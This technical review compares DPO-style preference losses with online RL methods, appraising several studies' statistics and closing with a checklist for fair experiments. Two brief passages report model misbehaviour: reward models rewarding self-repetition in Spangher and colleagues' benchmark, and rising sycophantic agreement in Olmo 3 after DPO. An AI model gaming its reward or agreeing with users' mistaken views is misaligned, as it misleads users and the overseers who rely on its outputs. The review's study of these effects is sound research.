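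| APO-zero | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8% | 20.3% | 13.5% |

Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on all three measures. The pairwise losses' AlpacaEval 2 scores span only 1.5 points, which is too little to rank them. ORPO has the highest single score but the lowest average across the three settings of the four, so its first place depends on one good setting.

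The choice between log-ratios and odds had no consistent effect. ORPO and ASFT both use odds, yet ORPO scored 7.4 points higher on each benchmark.

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to compare the groups. There are 70 ways to choose four methods from eight, and only one of them picks the best four. If the type of loss had no effect, that split would have a probability of 1/70, or 0.014, which is the lowest p-value the test can produce. The 8B models gave this p-value on both the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate and MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers scored from 1 to 10. The team used a different judge for MT-Bench, Kimi K2.5, so the result does not depend only on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments.

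Choosing the best of many runs favours methods with more runs, which put the winning methods at a disadvantage here. On Llama 3.1 8B, the main search covered 24–36 combinations of β and learning rate for each pointwise loss, 18 each for DPO and IPO, and only seven for SimPO. Each combination had only one training run, so the test doesn't measure how much the results would change with another seed.

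#### Other models and tasks

On Mistral 7B, all the pairwise losses again beat all the pointwise ones. The results on Llama 3.2 3B were mixed. The pairwise group led by 1.4 points on Arena-Hard and 1.5 on uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 (p = 0.014 for both), but by only 0.5 on the length-controlled measure (p = 0.057), and the groups were level on MT-Bench. There was no clear difference on Reddit summaries with the 3B model, where seven of the eight losses beat the dataset's summaries in 90% to 93% of comparisons and ASFT did so in 87%.

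The team tested the losses on mathematics, where answers can be checked without a judge model. It trained Qwen 2.5 models on 52,864 pairs of worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over six sets of problems. At 7 billion parameters, models trained with pairwise losses averaged 28.9–30.2% and those trained with pointwise losses averaged 28.4–29.4%, so the ranges overlap. At 14 billion, the pairwise range was 31.5–32.8%, above the pointwise range of 30.8–31.0%.

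Two further mathematics experiments kept the score fixed and changed only whether the loss used the difference between two scores or each score separately. The first used AlphaPO's score, a function of the average token probability, and the second used the forward-KL score. At 14 billion parameters, the pairwise loss, which uses the difference, led by 2.4 points with AlphaPO's score and 0.9 with the forward-KL score. At 7 billion, the leads were only 0.2 and 0.3 points. These experiments isolate the form of the loss better than the main comparison does, because the eight losses in the main comparison also differ in other ways.

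#### Quality against KL divergence

Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted length-controlled win rate against KL divergence, using the best learning rate at each β. On the 8B model, the pairwise losses reached higher win rates, but the confidence intervals overlapped. On the 3B model and on the Reddit summaries, the plots did not separate the two groups of losses. The plots are therefore stronger evidence for a difference in peak quality than for a difference at every KL value.

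The KL figures are also approximate, because the team sampled the responses at temperature 0.9 from only the 40 most likely tokens at each position.

#### How much supervised data the methods need

In another experiment, the team repeated the supervised stage with between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 207,865 conversations, then applied each loss to the resulting models. With 10% of the data, or about 21,000 conversations, all the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score. DPO and IPO did best with only 1–5%. This suggests that a small supervised dataset is enough for general chat, though the experiment used only one base model and one benchmark.

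#### Why pairwise losses might do better

The proposed explanation is that a pointwise loss generally trains the average score of the answers to a prompt, but a pairwise loss does not, because adding the same amount to both answers' scores leaves the pairwise loss unchanged.

Suppose the preferred answer has log-odds of 3 and the rejected answer has log-odds of 1, so the model already ranks them correctly. With β = 1, ASFT raises the preferred answer's log-odds with a strength of 0.05 and lowers the rejected answer's with a strength of 0.73, so the average of the two falls. ORPO's preference term pushes them apart with a strength of 0.12 on each.

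Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use up some of a model's capacity in shifting the average score for each prompt. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one it cannot learn the difficult comparisons with either type of loss, so pairwise losses should have an advantage only at intermediate difficulty. They simulated this with neural networks of one to eight hidden units. When the average score was the same for every prompt, all the losses were equally accurate. When half the prompts had higher average scores, the pairwise losses did better with three hidden units, but the gap closed in networks with more than four.

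The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but "intermediate difficulty" is hard to define for a real task. So far, the main sign that a task has intermediate difficulty is the gap that the difficulty is supposed to explain. A measure of difficulty chosen before training would make the theory testable.

The four pointwise losses in the study also lack any estimate of the prompt's value. DRO learns this estimate and QRPO calculates it, and QRPO matched or beat DPO and SimPO in its own paper. The study's results are therefore good reason to prefer a pairwise loss when the data consist of pairs, but they do not show that every pointwise method is worse. A pairwise loss cannot be used on a log with one rating per prompt.

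### Twenty variants of DPO on one mathematics dataset

Li ran about 240 experiments in one code base with largely fixed settings. The models were versions of Qwen 2.5 Instruct with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on preference pairs built from their own answers to the 7,473 school mathematics problems in GSM8K's training set. The learning rate was always 1e-6, and DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO all used β = 0.1.

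The largest experiment trained DPO and 19 alternatives on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five seeds each. The table shows a selection.

| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
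| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | Below 0.0001 |

With a single planned comparison, ORPO's p-value of 0.013 would count as significant at the usual 5% level. But if all 19 alternatives were really equal to DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons:

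0.05 / 19 = 0.0026

The correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. After it was applied, no alternative was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

Li concludes that changes to the loss bring negligible gains, but the experiment could not have detected small ones. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, and an alternative with the same variation would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected significance threshold. ORPO's 4-point lead may therefore be real. Li says the test had 80% power to detect differences of 0.8 standard deviations, but by the usual calculation, five runs per method give that power only for differences of about two standard deviations, even before the correction.

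Another doubt concerns the random seeds. Li found that the code did not pass the seed to the component that orders the training data, so runs with different seeds received the data in the same order. Twelve of the 20 methods had identical final losses in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with the differences in accuracy between those runs. Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. DPO's score fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%, but their order stayed the same.

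### SimPO from last to first

In Li's comparison, SimPO was the worst of the offline methods on the smaller models but the best on the largest. In the table, strict scoring accepts an answer only if it is in the required format, while flexible scoring extracts the final number from the text.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
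| SFT | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under flexible scoring, DPO is the best method at 7 billion parameters and SimPO comes fourth of five. SimPO's first place therefore depends on how reliably it formats its answers. Formatting matters if another program reads the output, but it is a different skill from solving the problem. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal.

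Formatting distorts the 3B results even more. The starting model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. After training, flexible accuracy fell to 41–44%, so the apparent improvement from SFT and DPO came with a large loss in correct answers.

In the main comparison, Li also trained the 7B models differently from the smaller ones, using LoRA at 7 billion parameters but updating all the weights of models up to 3 billion. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li trained the 3B model both ways and found little difference. But the strict scores were so low that this check mostly compares formatting. LoRA also commonly needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and Li used 1e-6 for both. Full fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters would show whether LoRA caused the reversal.

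SimPO's settings make its poor results at small sizes hard to interpret. Li used γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, whereas the recommended β is 2 to 2.5. With Li's settings, a pair's weight falls to one half only at a gap of 5 nats per token, ten times the gap at β = 2 and γ = 1. Training therefore kept giving high weight to pairs that the model already ranked correctly. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics runs, SimPO did best at β = 20, 200 times Li's value.

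The differences nearly disappeared on other tests. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, five of the 1.5B models scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, and their averages on three tests of general reasoning were within 0.5 points of each other. No trained model's average on the general tests differed from the starting model's by more than 0.3 points. Training on GSM8K changed performance on other tests little, so these results are weak evidence about which loss is better for broad training data.

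### Seventeen algorithms on a 2B model

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,500 experiments on Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. Their benchmark covers 17 algorithms by their count, including DRO, which the other two studies leave out. For each algorithm, they searched over three learning rates, three KL penalty weights and three values of one setting specific to that algorithm.

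A Gemma model with 7 billion parameters then compared each trained model's answers with those of the supervised model on 200 prompts. These are the win rates for six methods that learn directly from preferences or scores:

| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpful and Harmless dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, with new answers sampled during training | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Generalised preference optimisation | 64% | 49% |
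| DRO | 61% | 58% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

Spangher and colleagues name DPO and IPO among the consistently top-performing algorithms. The evidence supports this for IPO only on summaries, because on dialogues IPO matched the supervised model. Their DPO implementation collected new preferences during training, so its results do not test the offline method. DPO's 18-point lead over IPO on dialogues could come from the new preferences, the loss or both.

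DRO and KTO were too close to rank. DRO scored 4 points higher than KTO on summaries and 1 point lower on dialogues, but with 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. These results neither clearly support nor contradict the larger advantage that Richemond and colleagues found for DRO-V.

The judge adds uncertainty because Spangher and colleagues estimate its accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, a model that really won 60% of comparisons would appear to win 54%, and one that always won would appear to win only 70%. One online method scored 75%, so either chance raised its score or the judge's mistakes favour some models. They also warn that some models earned high rewards by repeating themselves, and one summary printed in the paper just repeats the fragment "increa".

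In this benchmark, β is an extra weight that keeps the policy near the supervised model, alongside a separate KL weight, so its values do not carry over to a standard implementation. The best β for DPO on summaries was zero, which would make the standard DPO loss constant and stop it from training the model.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

| | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Li | Spangher and colleagues |
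|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 3–14 billion | 0.5–7 billion | 2 billion |
| Training tasks | Chat, summaries, mathematics | GSM8K | Summaries, dialogues |
| β | Separate search for each loss | Fixed, mostly at 0.1 | Three values of an extra weight |
| Repeated training | One run per setting on chat | Up to five seeds, with a bug | Not the focus |
| KL plotted against quality | Yes | No | No |
| Best-supported result | Pairwise losses beat the tested pointwise ones on 7B–8B chat models | No alternative significantly beat DPO at 1.5B | IPO did well on summaries but not on dialogues |

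Li and Gorbatovski et al. both found that DPO is hard to beat by a clear margin under the same training conditions. Both also found that results on small models do not reliably predict results on larger ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li found no disadvantage for pointwise losses. KTO and Cal-DPO scored slightly above DPO, and a form of anchored preference optimisation scored slightly below it. This is consistent with the weak differences Gorbatovski et al. found on their 3B model.

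The two studies' results differ most for SimPO, which matched the other pairwise losses in one study and finished far behind them in the other. The difference in β is the most likely cause. A comparison with fixed settings measures how well each loss works at those settings, which can be useful to someone who cannot run a search over settings, but it can't establish which loss is better after tuning.

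ORPO's results vary even more. It had the highest average in Li's 20-method experiment and the highest AlpacaEval 2 score on Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B model. But in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026), ORPO lowered the average MT-Bench score of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct from 6.33 to 2.12 and that of a 4B Qwen3 model from 7.35 to 5.41, while barely changing SmolLM3 3B's. DPO and SimPO kept all three models within 0.3 points of their starting scores. A drop as large as Llama's suggests that the training run failed, and unsuitable settings are a likely cause. A single ORPO result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the starting model, the learning rate and the exact loss.

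None of these studies includes CoPG or ShiQ, so the evidence that these two methods achieve higher reward than DPO at the same KL comes mainly from Clavier and colleagues' tests on R7B.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. **Use the same starting checkpoint, data and number of updates for every method.** Report the starting model's score as well, so that readers can see how much the preference training added.

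2. **Search β separately for each loss.** In Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs on Llama 3.1 8B, the best values were 0.003 for DPO, 0.0003 for Cal-DPO and 1 for SimPO. Even for DPO alone, the best value ranged from 0.003 on chat to 0.1 on mathematics. Give each method the same number of runs, and extend the range if the best value lies at its edge.

3. **Choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.** Showing the average of the best three settings, as Gorbatovski and colleagues do, reveals methods that depend on a single good run.

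4. **Retrain the chosen settings with several seeds.** Check that the seed really changes the order of the data. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, each method needs roughly 16 · (s/d)² runs, where s is the standard deviation between seeds and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. With s = 2 points and d = 2 points, that means 16 runs each.

5. **Count the comparisons before looking at the results.** With 19 alternatives to DPO and a threshold of 0.05/19, the 16 in that formula becomes about 30. Testing two or three promising alternatives properly is usually a better use of compute than testing 19 with a few runs each.

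6. **Score the answers in more than one way.** For chat, report length-controlled and uncorrected win rates, average length and the verdict of a second judge. For mathematics, report strict and flexible accuracy. If the ranking changes, as it did for SimPO at 7 billion parameters, say which measure matters for the intended use.

7. **Plot quality against KL divergence on newly sampled answers.**

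8. **Repeat the comparison at the size and on the task where the model will be used.** If that is too expensive for every method, use small models to find faulty code and unstable settings, and keep DPO and at least one close competitor for the full-size test.

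## When sampling new answers is worth the cost

After an offline run, a team can stop, repeat the offline step on answers from the newly trained policy, or switch to online reinforcement learning. The last two options produce new answers that have to be judged, so they usually require a reward model or an automatic test.

| Option | New answers | Source of judgements | Extra engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
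| Fixed dataset | None | Existing labels | None |
| Repeated offline rounds (iterated DPO) | One batch per round | Reward model, tests or annotators | A generation and labelling job between rounds |
| Online DPO or GRPO | Throughout training | Reward model or tests | Generation servers that receive the latest weights |
| PPO | Throughout training | Reward model or tests | The same, plus a value network |

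Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. This average replaces the value network that PPO trains.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 H200 GPUs and used 8 more just to generate answers (*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*). The cost rises when the model has to use outside tools. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an agent that searches the web (*OffSeeker*). Fifty training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

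### The same loss on stored and new answers

Many comparisons of online and offline training also change the loss, which makes the effect of new answers hard to isolate. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both. They relabelled four preference datasets with an 11-billion-parameter gold model and trained the offline policies directly on these labels. For the online policies, they trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same labels and used it to compare pairs of new answers, so neither method had more information about the gold model's preferences.

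As KL increased, quality rose and then fell for both online and offline policies, but the online policies generally won more often at the same KL. Their peak quality was also higher on all four datasets, by a wider margin on Reddit summaries and helpfulness dialogues than on the other two. Tuning does not explain the online lead, because the offline results came from a search over learning rates, β and training lengths, while the online runs used one setting.

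The team then tested five possible explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New answers cover more possibilities | Train offline on a shuffled copy of the online run's data | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The stored answers are poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Win rate only slightly above the supervised model's |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy on stored pairs with its win rate | Accuracy did not predict win rate |
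| The pairwise loss causes the problem | Train only on the winner of each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The policy is too small | Train policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed only slowly |

Training on the online run's data in its original order reproduces the online run, so shuffling the data changes only when the policy is trained on each answer. In the original order, each pair contains answers that the policy was likely to generate at that point in training. A little shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling made the result much worse.

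The evidence still partly supports the coverage explanation. When the loss used only the winners, shuffled online data gave about the same results as online training. With IPO, the shuffled data also closed much of the gap for larger policies on two of three datasets.

In the test of answer quality, the final online policy wrote very good answers, but training on comparisons between them barely helped a model that rarely wrote anything similar. Pairs with one answer from the supervised model and one from an early online checkpoint worked better than pairs from an early and a late checkpoint. Adding the starting model's own answers to the dataset is therefore worth trying before online training.

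Offline policies picked the better answer in 60–70% of stored pairs. Online policies did so in fewer than 50%, yet they wrote better answers. This is another reason not to choose a checkpoint by its accuracy in the training log.

### How often the answers need replacing

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they copied the latest weights to the model that generates answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on mathematics, where a program checked the final answer, and on chat prompts, where a reward model scored the answers. In their offline version, the model learned from answers that the starting model had generated before training began.

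| Method | Weights updated | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – | – |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% | 55.0% |

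The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled. On mathematics, the four versions with fresh answers were too close to rank, because each score has a standard error of more than a point. Replacing the answers every 100 steps gave the full benefit on mathematics, and this schedule lets generation run as a separate batch job instead of alongside every update.

The chat gains are larger but less certain. The two judges' scores differ by more than 20 points on the online policies, and the checkpoints were selected using the same reward model that supplied the training signal. No KL figures are reported with the scores, so we can't tell how far each policy had moved from its starting point. Xiong and colleagues' experiments with hybrid DPO separately support sampling new answers.

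Sampling new answers without scoring them is a compromise that requires fewer resources. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song et al. (2024) apply the preference loss to stored pairs and use unlabelled new answers only to control the KL divergence. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), outperformed DPO and does not need a reward model. It addresses drift towards answers outside the dataset, but provides no feedback on which of the policy's new answers are good.

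### How much PPO adds to DPO

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much each part of the process contributes. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a supervised model built on Llama 2, and averaged scores over six areas: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8 |
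| DPO, range over 14 preference datasets | 51.5–61.0 |
| PPO on the best dataset, with a 13B reward model | 62.2 |
| PPO with a 70B reward model | 62.8 |
| PPO with a 70B reward model and extra mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 |

Replacing DPO with PPO raised the average score by 0.7 points over five datasets, while the choice of dataset changed it by 9.5 points. A small change to the UltraFeedback labels gave DPO the same gain as switching to PPO. Its score rose from 60.3 to 61.0 when the labels used the average of each answer's ratings on separate qualities instead of its overall rating.

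On average, PPO scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Almost all of the safety gain came from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where DPO had made the model much less safe. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by at most 0.7 points.

A better reward model helped PPO less than its results in choosing among sampled answers suggested. When used to choose the best of 16 answers, the 70B reward model improved on the supervised model by 10.3 points and the 13B by 5.8, but using the larger one in PPO raised the policy's average by only 0.6 points. The exception was mathematics, where the 70B reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, the best policy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the supervised model. DPO cannot use such prompts without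 judged answers to them.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found larger differences, especially on programming. They used Llama 2 7B for the dialogue experiments and Code Llama 34B for the programming ones.

| Test | Supervised model | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless, reward-model score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
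| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The DPO model scored zero on CodeContests because the run failed and the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. The model had trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than on its own attempts. Offline DPO worked on programming in the LeetCode experiment in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, so Xu and colleagues' result doesn't show that programming requires online training.

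PPO needed careful tuning too. A basic implementation with a batch size of 64 lowered the score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages (the estimates of how much better an answer is than expected), using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model raised the score to 44.4%. A team that moves to PPO without time to tune it may end up with a worse model than it started with.

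### Why a reward model can help at all

A reward model trained on the same comparisons as DPO cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do, and using it to label new answers adds no human judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that fitting a reward model and optimising against it gives the same policy as DPO if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, the policy class contains the best solution, and training finds the exact optimum. This holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage.

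In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, however, online DPO clearly beat offline DPO, even though the reward model started from the same supervised checkpoint and used the same comparisons. They trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries, with the DPO loss for both policies. For each prompt in the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair. The result held over three random seeds, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

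One explanation for the advantage of online training is that checking an answer can be easier to learn than producing one. A model can judge a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a route it has to choose the right turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model gives one score to a finished summary, while DPO has to express the same preference through the probability of every token, which depends on how the summary might continue. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a reward model trained on the same comparisons will be more accurate than DPO's implicit reward. Online training then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

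Several results support this account:

- Reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and were better at choosing the best of many summaries.
- A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is a fairly simple task.
- Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly helped, so the gain did not come from the amount of new text.
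- When the summaries were only two words long, which makes writing them about as simple as judging them, online training added at most about 1 point.
- When the reward was word overlap with a particular human-written summary, online training added nothing.

The last two tests are the most direct, because Swamy and colleagues predicted that the online advantage would disappear in both, but other explanations remain possible. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement with any method. In the overlap test, a reward model that can't predict the human-written summary gives poor labels, which would also remove the advantage. Under the theory, the gap should also close with enough human comparisons, but it stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points across the dataset sizes they tried.

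The account suggests a small test before another round of training. The offline policy generates 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, the reward model chooses the best answer to each prompt, and an independent judge compares it with a randomly selected one of the other 15. If the reward model's choices win clearly, the policy can still learn from it. If they don't, better labels are likely to help more than further sampling.

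### Offline stages in current training recipes

Several openly documented models use an offline stage and then reinforcement learning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were both trained in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program scores each answer, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution.

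| Model | Offline stage | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | DPO | Mathematics problems and prompts with checkable constraints |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | DPO on about 200,000 pairs | GRPO variant on about 105,000 prompts, including mathematics, code and instruction following |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | DPO on about 260,000 pairs | The same stage as Think |
| SmolLM3 3B | Anchored preference optimisation | None described |
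| OffSeeker 8B | DPO on about 21,000 pairs | None |

Open-ended conversation is still mostly trained offline, because no program can decide which of two friendly explanations is better. Olmo 3's Instruct preference pairs include 125,000 judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Reinforcement learning is used mainly for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, code and explicit formatting instructions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) is the source for the OLMo 2 prompts, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) is the source for the Olmo 3 figures.

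The offline stage also helps with these checkable tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares 7-billion-parameter models after 1,000 steps of RLVR. Models that went straight from supervised fine-tuning to RLVR averaged 71.9% on ten tests. Adding DPO between the two stages raised the average to 74.1% and improved scores on eight of the ten. Both groups ended at a similar level on tests that the reinforcement learning targeted directly, so DPO helped mainly on the others. This benefit came from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, because further supervised training on the preferred answers alone lowered every score.

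An offline stage can also introduce faults that later training does not remove. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken view, more than doubled after DPO and remained high after RLVR. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training only on pairs from "delta learning", which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. A reward for correct arithmetic does not penalise sycophancy, so it needs a separate test after the offline stage.

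Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) shows how well a small model can perform without reinforcement learning. In its preference data, the preferred reasoning answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. After training on this data, the model scored higher on mathematics, science, coding, chat and several languages, but did worse on long documents. Hugging Face traced the decline mainly to earlier training on reasoning, and noted that the preference data contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. Averaging the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint, which counted for 10% of the average, restored long-document performance. Other recipes mix offline and online training, as Cohere did by alternating between them for Command A.

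*WildTrace* (2026) retrained Olmo 3 7B's DPO stage in a single epoch on eight GPUs, which gives a sense of how much compute the offline stage needs at this scale.

### Offline training for research agents

Sampling costs most in web research, even though online training seems well suited to agents that have to react to whatever their searches return. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained OffSeeker entirely offline, with supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 recorded research sessions followed by DPO. For the DPO stage, the fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, a language model scored the attempts, and the researchers paired the two best with the two worst. This amounts to one round of sampling from the model that DPO started from, the kind of data Tang and colleagues found most useful.

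| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B, supervised only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 |
| OffSeeker 8B, with DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 |
| WebExplorer 8B, with online training | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 |
| WebSailor-V2 30B, supervised only | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| WebSailor-V2 30B, with online training | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 |

All three benchmarks test multi-step research. Over the six benchmarks in the paper, OffSeeker beat WebExplorer, a model of the same size, on three and lost on three. This supports Zhou and colleagues' claim that a small agent can be competitive without online training. However, most of OffSeeker's performance came from supervised fine-tuning, and DPO added 1.0 to 3.9 points. Online training added 15.8 points to WebSailor-V2 on BrowseComp-ZH, but it lowered the score of the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive agent by 0.6. The agents differ in size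 and training data, so these results aren't a controlled comparison of the two methods.

Zhou and colleagues report no search fees during OffSeeker's training, but recording the sessions required live searches. They measured 11 tool calls per question on a sample of their tasks, and at that rate 33,000 sessions would take about 370,000 calls. Other teams can reuse the published sessions without paying for those searches again. The DPO pairs may be less useful for training other models, because they contain OffSeeker's own attempts, and another starting model might rarely produce similar ones.
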